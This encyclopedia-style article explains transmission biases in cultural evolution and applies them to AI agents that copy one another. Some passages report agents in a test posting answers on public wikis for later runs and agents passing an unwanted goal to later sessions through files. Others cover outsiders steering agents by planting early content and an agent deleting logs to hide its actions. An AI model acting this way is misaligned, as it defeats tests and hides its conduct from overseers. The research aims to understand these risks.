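# Transmission biases in cultural evolution and among AI agents

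## What a transmission bias is, in people and in AI agents

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, skills, customs and other things people learn from one another change over time. Researchers in the field treat this change as an evolutionary process that broadly resembles the evolution of species but differs in many details. One of the forces behind it is transmission bias, a tendency of learners to copy some things more often than their share of the population would predict. People tend to copy what is common, what seems to work, what respected people do and what suits their own minds. In the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2024) explains that "bias" has only the statistical sense of "nonrandom", so the word does not imply a fault.

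AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, and they now read one another's messages, notes and files. Whether they copy with the same biases as people is an empirical question, and asking it clearly requires specifying who copies what from whom.

### From one learner to a population

Social learning means acquiring a behaviour, belief or goal from others instead of working it out alone. The competing things that a learner could pick up are variants: two words for the same object, say, or three ways to tie a knot. Whoever the learner copies is the demonstrator. (Most of the literature says "model", a word that already has another job in writing about AI.)

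*Cultural Evolution*, a handbook chapter (Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2015), gives an example of how individual copying changes a population. A young hunter wants to know how long to make his arrows. He picks the three hunters who bring home the most game, measures their arrows and makes his own to the average length. If every newcomer learns this way and some length is best for hunting, then under many conditions the community's arrows will converge on that length over the generations, even if nobody understands aerodynamics.

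Chudek and colleagues argue that evolutionary adaptation has only three requirements. Individuals must vary, the variation must be heritable, and some variants must be more likely than others to survive and spread. The arrows meet all three, because hunters' arrows differ, a newcomer's arrows resemble those he has seen, and no one copies the arrows of poor hunters. On this view, adaptation doesn't require a gene-like unit that passes intact from one holder to the next, so it can occur even though averaging destroys any such unit.

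A weak tendency in each learner can have a large effect because it acts again at every round of copying. For example, imagine two equally common variants in a large population that is completely replaced each round. If the odds that a learner adopts the first variant are always 1.1 times what its share alone would give, its share rises from 50% to about 72% after ten rounds and to above 99% after fifty. The consequences of other individual rules are harder to guess, which is why the field relies so heavily on formal models. Mesoudi mentions that conformity can preserve differences between groups, and that copying prestigious people can set off a runaway race in displays of prestige, such as ever larger mansions.

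The first of those models date from 1973. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), public claims that genes determine intelligence prompted two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, to calculate how much of the resemblance between parents and children could come from learning. They borrowed the tools of population genetics and added routes that human genes do not take, such as learning from peers and unrelated elders. Their book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* followed in 1981. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson then brought in psychology. Their *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) set out most of the biases in the form researchers still use. Joseph Henrich and various co-authors later developed the account of which cues people use to decide whom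 to copy. His 2001 paper with Francisco Gil-White is the usual reference on prestige.

### The four biases

The baseline is unbiased copying, in which a learner adopts a variant with a probability equal to the variant's share among those the learner observes. If a new pupil sees seven in ten classmates wearing trainers and copies one at random, the pupil will wear trainers with a probability of 0.7. A response curve plots the probability of adoption against the variant's share, and for unbiased copying it is a straight diagonal line.

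Conformist bias makes a learner more likely to adopt the majority variant than that variant's share of the group would predict. A pupil who sees seven in ten classmates wearing trainers, and wears them with a probability of 0.85, is a conformist. Everyday speech and much of social psychology use "conformity" more loosely. If the pupil had almost never worn trainers before and now wears them half the time, the class has had an influence, but 0.5 is still less than 0.7. Majority-following is the better name for any movement towards the majority, whether or not it is strong enough to count as conformist bias. The distinction matters because a group of conformists amplifies its majority, while weaker majority-following does not necessarily do so.

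Success bias means copying demonstrators who do well, as when a hunter studies the best hunters' arrows or a shopkeeper stocks whatever the busiest shop nearby stocks. The term also covers copying variants that appear to produce good results, which is separately called payoff bias. For example, a shopkeeper may notice that shops with late hours are full and start opening late because of those results, regardless of who runs the shops.

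Prestige bias is copying demonstrators whom others respect, attend to or defer to. It can save a learner effort, because success can be slow and difficult to judge directly. Chudek and colleagues give the example of celebrities who sell milk, cologne and underpants. A footballer's results on the pitch are not evidence about cologne, but the public's attention to him still works as a cue.

Content bias favours a variant because of what it is, regardless of who holds it. For example, a story about a neighbour's affair survives retelling better than one about the neighbour's garden. Content bias can also work against a variant, and other influences can outweigh it. People have an inborn aversion to the taste of chili peppers, yet many cuisines of the Americas depend on them because children adopt the food preferences of those around them.

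Researchers usually sort these tendencies into content biases, which concern the thing copied, and context biases, which concern who holds it or how many do. Conformist and prestige bias are context biases. *Context congruence* reports that Boyd and Richerson originally divided biases by content, demonstrator and frequency. It proposes adding the possibility that people reproduce a variant simply because they are back in the setting where they learned it. Success bias can be either kind. Copying a successful person is a context bias, but Boyd and Richerson count choosing a variant because it works better than its rivals as a content bias.

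A context bias can spread things that have no merit of their own. Chudek and colleagues imagine a great hunter, Big Bruce, whose success might come from his spears, his choice of hunting ground, his haircut or his gods. An onlooker cannot tell which, so they may benefit from copying all of these, and the haircut then spreads along with the spears. A content bias acts on each variant separately, so it doesn't have this side effect. The review *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* cites recent research in which content biases are at least as important as context biases.

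### Choosing a variant and altering it

In the four biases described so far, learners choose among variants that already exist. But learners also change what they copy. Boyd and Richerson used the term guided variation for cases in which a learner takes up a variant, improves it by trial and error or by reasoning, and passes on the altered version. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, write that content bias changes only how common a variant is, so its strength depends on how much variety the population holds, whereas guided variation works even where there is no variety. If everyone in a village ties the same knot, a preference for better knots has no effect, but a villager can still find a better knot by experimenting.

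Learners also change what they copy without trying to. People don't retell *Cinderella* word for word. The pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur across versions, perhaps because they are especially memorable, and narrators rebuild the tale around them. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his colleagues hold that most culture works like this, with learners reconstructing what they hear. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have put more weight on selection among fairly faithful copies, as when parents pick a baby's name from the existing stock. Acerbi and Mesoudi see little real conflict between the two views and treat the balance between reconstruction and selection as an empirical question whose answer varies by domain. This kind of reconstruction and a preference for certain content both come from the learner's own mind, so it makes sense to count both as content bias. Guided variation then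 covers only the changes that a learner makes through its own search.

Software agents do this as well. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) studied populations of agents that work from skill files, written procedures that an agent reads before it attempts a task. In each round, an agent could revise one of its own files based on its results, copy the file a peer had just used, or do neither. Agents revised files they had copied, and other agents then copied those revisions. By the end, most agents' skills descended from only one or two of the population's first revisions. Guided variation produced the improvements, and copying determined which lineages survived.

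### Learners, demonstrators and channels among AI agents

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions and record of what it has read and done. In most of the cases that matter, the learner and the demonstrator are separate instances of the same model or of different models. They may differ in capability. In *GlossoGen* (2026), a study of the languages that groups of agents develop, only fairly strong models could invent a language, but weaker ones could then learn it.

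Two of the four main channels by which variants can travel between agents are messages and shared files. Messages pass between agents that run at the same time, while an agent can learn from a shared file long after the demonstrator has stopped running. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses an unplanned case. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on timed questions found that a few small public wikis accepted edits from inside the test environment, and they began to leave questions and answers there for other runs of the same test. Each arriving agent had to choose a page to write on, a username and a wording for its notes. In all three choices, the probability that an agent picked an option was close to that option's share of what the agent could see.

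Long-term memory is a store of notes that an agent's software reloads at the start of each session, so one instance can leave information for later ones. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave agents an unwanted goal that they could not yet act on and checked whether they wrote it down for a later session. When the researchers removed the memory tool, agents put the goal in an ordinary file instead in 74% of sessions. In practice, memory and shared files overlap, and removing one channel may only lead agents to use another.

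The remaining channel is training on other models' outputs. A developer collects text from one model and adjusts the weights of another so that it produces similar text. The learner is a whole model, so all its instances start with whatever it picks up and keep it without seeing any demonstrator. The developer also decides which outputs go into the training set, so a bias in this channel may come from the developer or an automatic filter as much as from the learner.

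These populations differ from human ones in two ways. First, most instances do not last long. On the wikis, the median time between an account's first edit and its last was two hours, and the agents remembered nothing afterwards, while the median page stayed up for about fifteen days. A human group usually includes somebody who remembers how things were done before. De Marzo and colleagues note that this population had no such members, and that anything passing from one wave of agents to the next had to pass through the pages. Second, agents in such a setting copy from written traces, so whoever writes the most can look like a majority.

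Many instances also share the same weights, which makes agreement between them weak evidence of copying. Two instances of one model may format a number identically because training gave them the same habit, though neither has seen the other's work. The human counterpart is what Chudek and colleagues call evoked culture, behaviour that comes from genetically encoded responses. To tell whether an agent copied, we therefore need to know the model's own leaning, meaning what it would choose or write without seeing others' work. On the wikis, this leaning had an effect even when every visible example went against it. Agents that saw only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time.

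Boyd and Richerson's models show that a population converges quickly if all its members alter what they copy in the same direction. People differ enough to weaken this effect, and experiments on human copying usually find a mixture of strategies. Instances of a single AI model share weights, so their alterations probably come much closer to being uniform, although differences in their instructions and memories will cause some variation.

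### Behaviours, stated opinions and goals

An agent can transmit a behaviour, a stated opinion or a goal to another agent. A behaviour might be a way of naming files or a trick for passing a test. A stated opinion is what an agent says it believes or prefers, and a goal is an outcome it pursues across different tasks. Evidence that one of these spreads does not show that the others do.

Suppose one agent deletes its log files to free disk space and another deletes them to hide what it has done. A third reads their notes and deletes its own logs. It has copied the behaviour but may have acquired neither aim. To show that it had acquired the aim of hiding, an experimenter would need to give it a task with no logs to delete and find that it concealed its actions in some other way. An agent could also adopt another agent's goal without copying its behaviour, by pursuing the goal with a method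 of its own. In *How to Count AIs*, an article on how the law could tell AI agents apart, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) say more generally that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. In their account, even instances that share weights can have different objectives, because an AI's objectives also depend on its instructions, its user's requests and its accumulated memories.

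The same caution applies to opinions, because an agent that changes its answer after reading that most others disagree may go on acting as before. People seem to notice this gap between statements and actions when they choose what to learn. Chudek and colleagues cite research in which children were more likely to become religious believers if their parents attended weekly services and gave money than if their parents only professed belief.

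The wiki record covers only behaviour (pages, names and wording), as do the skill files and the invented languages. Das and colleagues come closer to showing that goals are transmitted. In some of their runs, a later session with ordinary instructions carried out an earlier session's goal. But following a note once does not show that a session would pursue the same outcome in another task.

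## Copying without bias, and how a bias is detected

To detect a transmission bias, researchers need to know what a population looks like without one. This isn't obvious, because even learners who copy at random produce fashions, some very popular variants and many that never catch on.

### The neutral model

The standard description of unbiased copying is the neutral model, which comes from population genetics. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes a population of N individuals who each hold one variant. At every step, N newcomers replace them. Each newcomer either copies a random member of the previous step or, with a small probability μ (the innovation rate), invents a variant that nobody has held before. No newcomer considers how good a variant is, how common it is or who holds it.

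The case without innovation is the simplest. Suppose five of a village's hundred residents tie a certain knot. Each newcomer has a 5% chance of copying one of the five, so the expected number of users in the next round is again five, but the actual number could easily be three or eight. The following round starts from that new number, with no tendency to return to five. This random change is called drift. Eventually either nobody or everybody ties the knot, and after that its share cannot change.

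The chance that everybody ends up with the knot is exactly 5%. Drift has no direction, so the average share across many such villages stays at 5%. Since each village ends at either 0% or 100%, one in twenty must end at 100%. Tracing the copies backwards gives the same answer. The final villagers' knots all descend from a single original villager, who is equally likely to be any of the hundred.

Drift is weaker in large populations. In a population of N people, a variant's share p typically changes by √(p(1−p)/N) in one round, so a variant at 50% moves by about five percentage points among 100 people and by half a point among 10,000. In simulations from the textbook chapter *Unbiased transmission*, one of two variants sometimes disappeared within 200 rounds in a population of 100, but rarely in a population of 10,000.

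Innovation keeps adding new variants, each of which starts with one holder. In a large population, the chance that no newcomer copies that holder in the next round is about 37%, so most new variants vanish quickly. A few spread by chance, and once a variant has many holders, a single round with little copying is unlikely to eliminate it. Bentley and colleagues simulated 250 individuals for 1,000 steps and counted how often each variant appeared. The counts roughly followed a power law, in which every tenfold rise in popularity reduces the number of variants by the same factor. At an innovation rate of 0.4%, that factor was about 32.

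Under unbiased copying, the mix of variants depends on population size N and innovation rate μ only through their product. The probability that two random individuals hold the same variant is 1/(1 + 2Nμ), which is one in three for 250 individuals and an innovation rate of 0.004. A population twice as large with half the innovation rate gives the same result. The dominance of one variant is therefore not evidence that anyone preferred it or that learners favoured the majority.

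### First names and pottery

In a 1990 US census sample of 6.3 million people, Bentley and colleagues found a few very common first names and thousands of rare ones, in roughly the proportions the neutral model predicts. The distribution was steeper for women's names, which fits a higher innovation rate. About 2.3 new girls' names entered the top 1,000 for every 10,000 births, compared with 1.6 new boys' names.

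They also examined pottery from farming settlements along the Merzbach, a stream near Bonn, where potters used 35 decorative motifs between about 5300 and 4850 BC. The motif counts followed power laws with almost the same slope at four settlements, which suggested that potters copied one another across the valley. Patent citations fitted less well, perhaps because patent rules require applicants to cite relevant work. The researchers concluded that all three were changing neutrally, but warned that geneticists had often struggled to tell neutral models from models with selection.

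Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, tracked American names from year to year, using records of 245 million people. Names given to more than one baby in 100 declined by an average of 1.6% a year, while those given to about one in 10,000 grew by 1.4%. Under the neutral model, a name's popularity would not affect its expected growth in this way. The patterns in France, Norway and the Netherlands were similar. Parents as a group seem to avoid common names, the reverse of conformist bias. Biblical names also outperformed other names at every level of popularity, which looks like a content bias.

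The pottery is just as ambiguous. Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016), in *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data*, point out that earlier studies of the Merzbach pots reached different conclusions. One inferred anti-conformity, a preference for rare variants, because the pots were more diverse than the neutral model predicts. Another inferred unbiased copying from the frequency distribution. When Crema and colleagues simulated the potters' choices, none of the kinds of fixed rule they tried could reproduce the counts from 5,804 vessels over about 180 years. In the best fit, potters favoured rare motifs in the earlier phases and common ones later, but the estimates were too imprecise to exclude other histories.

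### Why totals do not reveal the rule

Researchers call this problem equifinality. Deffner, Fedorova and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bridging theory and data* that many competing processes can be compatible with the same pattern in the data. Better records reduce the problem but don't remove it. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) simulated populations in which people learned from parents, peers or unrelated elders, then checked whether the results differed enough to tell these routes apart. They report in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* that change over time was more informative than the mix of variants at one moment. Kandler and colleagues advise researchers to use such data to rule out unlikely processes instead of trying to identify the single correct one.

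Even a long time series can fit two different copying rules. Newberry and Plotkin found that in American registrations of pedigree dogs, rare breeds grew and common ones slowly declined, as if buyers disliked popular breeds. But a simulation in which buyers preferred newer breeds produced the same relationship between popularity and growth. The only reason to prefer the second explanation was that the breeds went through cycles of boom and bust.

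Turnover in lists of the most popular items has the same limitation. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, applied this measure to the vocabulary of scientific abstracts. They found signs of modest conformist bias both before 2023 and after, when language models were in wide use. However, they note that aggregated data cannot establish what individuals do.

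### The response-curve test

A more direct test uses individual choices. For each learner, a researcher records what share of the visible examples had a given variant and whether the learner adopted it. Plotting the rate of adoption against that share gives the response curve, which is a diagonal line under unbiased copying and S-shaped under conformist bias. With two variants, for example, conformist learners might adopt one 15% of the time when its share is 30%, and 85% of the time when its share is 70%.

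A content preference moves the curve to one side. Learners who favour a variant adopt it more often than its share predicts, whether it is rare or common. If the preference only affects the choice among the examples learners see, the curve still starts at 0 and ends at 1, because they can't choose a variant they haven't seen. If learners can also produce the variant without seeing an example, the curve starts above 0, and its starting height measures how often they do so.

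The test can mislead if the horizontal axis shows the share in the whole population instead of the share each learner saw. Suppose every villager learns by copying a random one of the same five elders, four of whom tie knot A. While 60% of the village uses knot A, newcomers adopt it 80% of the time. Judged against the village share, they look like conformists, even though they pay no attention to the majority. Preferences can also look like conformity when a researcher pools many variants, because the variants people like tend to become common. A sound test therefore needs a record of what each learner could see and a measure of what learners do without examples.

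### Three choices on a public wiki

The wikis that OpenAI's test agents used provide an unusually good record of this kind. Four independent researchers worked with the wikis' operator to publish the full edit history, although OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Each agent had to look up a figure on a public statistics site, wait ten to ninety minutes and then answer a variation of the same question, usually five or six times in all. Notes from agents further along were therefore useful to the rest.

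De Marzo and colleagues analysed the 1,201 usernames with at least one edit to a page about a test task. The agents could look only at the page itself and a feed of the latest edits across the wiki, so the researchers could reconstruct what was visible before each edit and draw response curves for all three choices the agents made.

For their first edit on a task, 403 usernames opened a new page and 798 added to an existing one. The probability that an agent chose a particular existing page rose with the page's share of the last 100 lines of the feed, with a slope of 0.87, where 1 would be exact proportionality. A page's recent visibility affected this choice much more than its number of authors. Among pages with similar numbers of authors, those with ten lines in the feed were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. When visibility was similar, the probability roughly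 doubled once a page had a few authors, then stayed flat up to fifty authors.

This was enough to concentrate the agents on a few pages, because every edit moved the edited page back to the top of the feed. In a simulation, agents created a page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the feed. Simulated pages had a 2.8% chance of drawing at least 20 usernames, close to the actual 3.1%.

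The usernames were made of capitalised pieces, as in "Sector61ScoutJan12". Agents could choose any name, but their names contained only 256 distinct pieces, and "Open", "AI" and "Agent" were among the most frequent. For the eight kinds of piece the researchers tested, the response curve lay on the diagonal, so if two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too.

A neutral model with an innovation rate of 7% also reproduced the overall distribution of name pieces. It produced 252 distinct pieces and used the most popular one 477 times, compared with 432 in the record. Given the history of baby names, this fit is weaker evidence than the response curve. Some fashions may also have had causes other than copying. For instance, "OECD" became common in usernames on 20 June, but some test questions were about OECD statistics, so a batch of these could have produced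 the fashion.

The third choice was how to word a message. De Marzo and colleagues examined 17 conventions in which two forms competed, and measured how the form each username used first depended on the forms already on the page.

| Kind of convention | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
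| Typographic habits | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

A floor is the probability that an agent writes a form when every example in view has the other one. Agents that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and agents that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. The researchers interpret these floors as the model's own habits. This interpretation fits the differences between the rows, since a language model already has habits of capitalisation and number formatting before it sees any examples, but has no habit of using a label that another agent has just invented. However, the researchers did not run the same model without examples, so the floors measure its habits only indirectly.

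The page in front of an agent influenced it most, followed by the feed, while older material had little effect. In 348 cases where the majority on the page differed from the majority among recent uses elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. For names, the last 30 usernames carried a weight of 0.83 and the 30 before them 0.19. As a result, the wiki had more agreement within pages than between them.

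None of the three choices shows a clear conformist bias. A strong bias would have put rare options well below the diagonal and common ones well above it. A straight-line fit could still miss a slight S-shaped curve, which laboratory experiments on majorities can detect more easily because the researcher sets how common each option is.

The record has other weaknesses. Nobody logged what the agents read, so the curves relate their choices to what was visible and cannot show what they noticed. Usernames also don't match agents one to one, because an agent could rename itself and several agents could use the same generic name. De Marzo and colleagues argue that renaming can only weaken the copying they measured, but this is doubtful for wording, because an agent that changed its name and repeated its own phrase on the same page would look like a newcomer copying the page.

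It is also unclear how the agents found the wiki. The software developer Simon Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the site in training. If so, the agents went there because of a tendency they shared, and copying explains only what they did next.

### When the first writer sets the convention

The floors determine how much history matters. De Marzo and colleagues describe the choice between two forms, A and B, with a straight line:

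P = a + (1 − a − b) × s

Here P is the probability that an agent writes form A, s is A's share of what the agent sees, and a and b are the floors of A and B. Suppose that everyone in a large population follows this rule, sees the whole population and is replaced each round. The share of A then moves towards a/(a + b), wherever it starts. With floors of 0.20 and 0.08, A settles at about 71%, and the distance to that level halves in about two rounds. These floors add up to 0.28, the average sum for typographic habits. With floors that add up to 0.09, as for the coined names, halving the distance takes about seven rounds. If both floors are zero, the share isn't pulled in either direction and drifts as in the neutral model.

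Under those conditions, going first is a large advantage. The first entry on a blank page makes up 100% of what the next agent sees. If agents have no leaning and copy only from the page, every later agent must repeat that entry, because the page never contains an alternative. A rival form that arrives when the page already holds 99 entries starts with a 1% share, and its expected share stays at 1%.

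A small floor on how often agents depart from a uniform page weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If each agent departs 5% of the time, the chance that the next ten agents all keep to the first form is about 60%. If each departs 14% of the time, the chance is about 22%.

De Marzo and colleagues see a safety risk in this, because an outsider could steer such a population by writing on the right page early or during a quiet period, without access to the model or its instructions. They expect new procedures, names and claims about the right answer to be easiest to plant, because agents have few existing habits in these areas. The wiki study did not plant anything to test this, and an agent that readily adopts a new label for the fourth question may still check a false answer to that question.

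## Why learners come to copy selectively

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that being able to copy doesn't necessarily make a population better off, even though copying takes less effort than working things out. If copying only saves effort, it spreads until it has no advantage over learning for oneself, and the population gains nothing. To do better, learners need rules about when and whom to copy.

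### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) invented a species called the snerdwump. Its environment has two possible states, each suited to a different behaviour. In every generation, an upheaval occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps investigate the environment, which always reveals the right behaviour but reduces the benefit of that behaviour by a fraction c. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which involves no such loss.

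An investigator's net benefit is always 1 − c. A copier's benefit depends on p, the share of the population that copies:

copier's benefit = (1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

Every copied behaviour goes back, through a chain of one or more steps, to somebody who investigated. The behaviour is still right unless there has been an upheaval since then, in which case it is as likely to do harm as good and is worth nothing on average. With more copiers, the chains get longer and the information older.

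Suppose that the chance of an upheaval is 10% and investigating uses up 30% of the benefit. Investigators get 0.70 whatever the others do. The first copier gets 0.90, because nearly everyone it might copy investigated one generation ago. Copiers get 0.82 when half the population copies and 0.47 when nine in ten do. Copying spreads when it yields more than 0.70 and declines when it yields less, so the population settles at about 74% copiers. Everyone then gets 0.70, the same as if nobody could copy. Researchers call this result Rogers' paradox. Rogers concluded only that if human culture does make people better off, the reason must be something this model leaves out.

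Copied information goes out of date in chains of language models too. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a small model over ten generations on sentences about where 2,000 fictional people lived. In one condition, each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, 30% of the text gave current addresses, and the previous generation's model wrote the rest. The model named an outdated city for 8% of people, compared with at most 3% when all its text was current. When each generation also inherited its predecessor's weights, the model named an outdated city for 21% of people.

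### Copying first and checking afterwards

Choosing better demonstrators does not by itself resolve Rogers's paradox. Rogers points out that his conclusion holds even if copiers learn more from some individuals than from others. Better choices make copying more rewarding, so more of the population copies, until copiers do only as well as investigators, who do no better than before. In Deffner and McElreath's model of populations with several age groups, age structure alone does not resolve the paradox either, but populations can become much better adapted if demographic processes also filter which behaviours are available to copy.

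The paradox no longer holds when the same individual can both copy and investigate. In *Critical Social Learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a learner that copies first, checks whether the copied behavior works, and investigates only if it doesn't.

Le works through this idea for people who need a fact and can find it out themselves, ask an AI model, or ask and then check the answer. A right answer is worth 1, finding out reduces the payoff by 0.30, and checking reduces it by 0.05. Without checkers, the population settles where the model is right 70% of the time and everyone's average payoff is 0.70. A checker who enters this population loses 0.05 every time and another 0.30 in the 30% of cases where the answer is wrong, so their average payoff is 0.86. Checkers therefore replace the people who always find out for themselves. They also end up with the right answer every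 time, so what they write makes the next model more accurate. This helps people who ask without checking, and their numbers grow until they and the checkers have the same average payoff. By then the model is right about 93% of the time, and the average payoff is about 0.93.

This works only if a check costs less than c(1 − c), which is 0.21 in the example. Above that, the paradox returns. Le derived these results mathematically and simulated them, but did not test them on real users.

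Differences between people also weaken the paradox. When Le varied how much payoff simulated people lost by finding out, from 0 to 0.60 while keeping the average at 0.30, the average payoff with the AI model was 0.84 instead of 0.70. The gains went to those who stood to lose the most by finding out.

### When copying pays

In Rogers' model, the first copier gets 1 − u and investigators get 1 − c, so copying can spread only if u, the rate at which the world changes, is smaller than c, the loss from trial and error. In Rogers' example, a rat that samples unfamiliar foods will sometimes eat poison, while a rat that eats what its elders eat is safer but misses new foods. Uncertainty also matters, since a learner who already knows the answer gains nothing by copying.

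People respond to some of these conditions. In *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016) analysed the answers of 74 people who picked the longest of several lines, saw what others had picked and then answered again. Participants relied more on others when there were more lines to choose from, when a right answer earned more money and when the researchers had replaced fewer of the displayed choices with random ones.

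Simple models can compare only a few strategies at a time. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) compared many through a computer tournament with a €10,000 prize and 104 entries. Each entry was a strategy for agents that faced 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs differed and changed over time. In each round an agent could try out a new behaviour, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew. Only the last of these earned a payoff. Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy.

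The top two strategies learned almost entirely by observing, although the organisers had expected a mixture of copying and trial and error to win. Trying something new took no longer than observing and gave more accurate information. In the first stage of the tournament, the observer learned nothing new from 53% of observations, mostly because it already knew the behaviour. Observing still worked well because agents normally used the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them tended to see good ones. When Rendell and colleagues changed the simulation so that agents no longer favoured their best behaviour, copying did poorly.

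The successful strategies also did most of their learning when payoffs dropped, a sign that the world had changed, and the winner gave less weight to older information. A version of the winner that could learn only by trial and error came last among the finalists.

However, the higher a finalist ranked in the tournament, the lower the average payoff tended to be in a population that used only that strategy. The strategies that copied most depended on others to discover new behaviours. In a population that used only one of these strategies, new behaviours came only from copying errors, and payoffs fell without those errors. The tournament also left out prestige, because agents could not recognise one another.

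### Where AI agents' copying rules could come from

Language models did not evolve to copy selectively, but a learner can come to do so through reward. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) had people choose repeatedly between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. The majority's choice usually brought a larger reward for one group, and the minority's choice did for the other. When new colours appeared, 92% of the first group followed the majority on the first trial, compared with 30% of the second. Simulated learners with no inherited tendencies also came to copy majorities, successful individuals and older individuals because doing so had brought rewards.

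AI agents could have acquired similar rules in at least five ways, which make different predictions.

| Possible source | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Models copy as people do, even before training as assistants | Train models with and without text in which people follow others |
| Human approval | Deference grows during this training and depends on who is speaking | Compare the model before and after, with the same claim from different speakers |
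| Examples in the prompt | Copying depends on how common and how close the examples are, even if they are meaningless | Present the same examples without attributing them to anyone |
| Sound inference | Copying depends on the agent's uncertainty and on its peers' accuracy and independence | Vary whether peers worked separately or repeated one source |
| Designers' choices | Copying changes with what agents see | Keep the model fixed and randomise what it sees |

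**Human text.** A language model first learns to predict text, mostly written by people, in which characters often give in to a majority or defer to an expert. The model may then do the same when it faces a majority or an expert itself. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) partly supports this explanation. Every model it tested conformed more before instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) than after, so the tendency doesn't depend on that training. But text predictors also tend to repeat patterns in their prompts, so the result doesn't show that the models learned conformity from human examples.

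**Human approval.** Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind people prefer. If raters like agreement, the model may learn to agree. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests this as a plausible reason for its finding that who was said to hold a belief, such as human experts or other language models, could matter more than the information the belief carried. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conforming because others may be right from conforming to fit in. Up to five of the six models tested did both, and the models' internal activity suggested that the two may involve different mechanisms.

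The drop in conformity after instruction tuning counts against a simple version of this explanation. Assistant training may make models less likely to follow an anonymous majority and more likely to defer to particular people. To find out, researchers would need to test the same model at each stage of training with both kinds of influence.

**Examples in the prompt.** Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in their input, with no change to their weights. They can do this without judging who wrote the examples or whether they were right. This fits the wiki agents well, since they copied arbitrary labels in proportion to how often the labels appeared in their input. De Marzo and colleagues found that when the word a username had used earlier differed from the near-synonym that dominated the current page, the agent switched to the page's word 77% of the time. But an agent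 might also switch to help others understand its notes, so the wiki record can't rule out a more deliberate reason.

Copying may be sound inference, since peers' answers are evidence of what is correct. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, where peers' answers should count most. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models readily moved to an answer close to their own but hardly ever to one far from it. Yet ten peers usually had no more influence than five, and sometimes had less, although ten should have been stronger evidence if they had worked independently. A model might reasonably discount peers it took to be near-duplicates, but there is no evidence that these models did so.

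Other results are harder to explain as sound inference. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied their neighbours' guesses more often than people did, but their copying was the least closely related to payoff. The study counted any guess near a neighbour's previous guess as a copy, which could overstate copying among agents that all began in the same place. But agents that began from scattered guesses scored even higher on this measure.

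Copying can also be sensible for each agent and still hurt the group. Jha and colleagues adapted the 2010 tournament for groups of ten agents running on one of three small language models. For one of the models, a copied option was better than anything the agent had found alone in 93% of comparable cases. Yet when that model's agents could observe one another, their groups tried fewer options and earned about half as much per unit of text processed as groups that could not. A simple hand-written algorithm did benefit from observing, so useful information was available. Economists would expect this problem, because rational agents may explore too little when they can learn from others' exploration instead, according to *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*.

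**Designers' choices.** The people who build a system decide which messages, files and scores its agents see. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, searched for good ways to make that decision. Their simulated agents played a game of combining elements to discover new ones, such as steam from water and fire. A language model wrote and revised programs that set which agent received which record of past attempts. Groups using the best program discovered 37% more elements than groups using the best standard method of sharing.

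The successful programs favoured recent discoveries and rare elements. Some warned agents about combinations that had already failed, and some split the population into groups that specialised before they shared their results. When Colas and colleagues kept the timing and the recipients but chose the records at random, groups did about as well as if they had shared nothing. The programs also worked for language-model agents, with a gain of 16%. All the programs relied on a central view of what every agent knew, which a designer may not have.

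Designers can therefore create a transmission bias without changing how any agent copies. If a shared feed shows only the highest-scoring work, agents that copy at random from it will spread successful methods. Filtering training data can also create a bias. Le trained a small model on its predecessors' output and kept only the half that the model rated most likely. After ten generations, the training text contained 5% of its original range of rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Le describes such filters as conformist because they favour what is already typical.

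### Do AI agents have to be open to memes?

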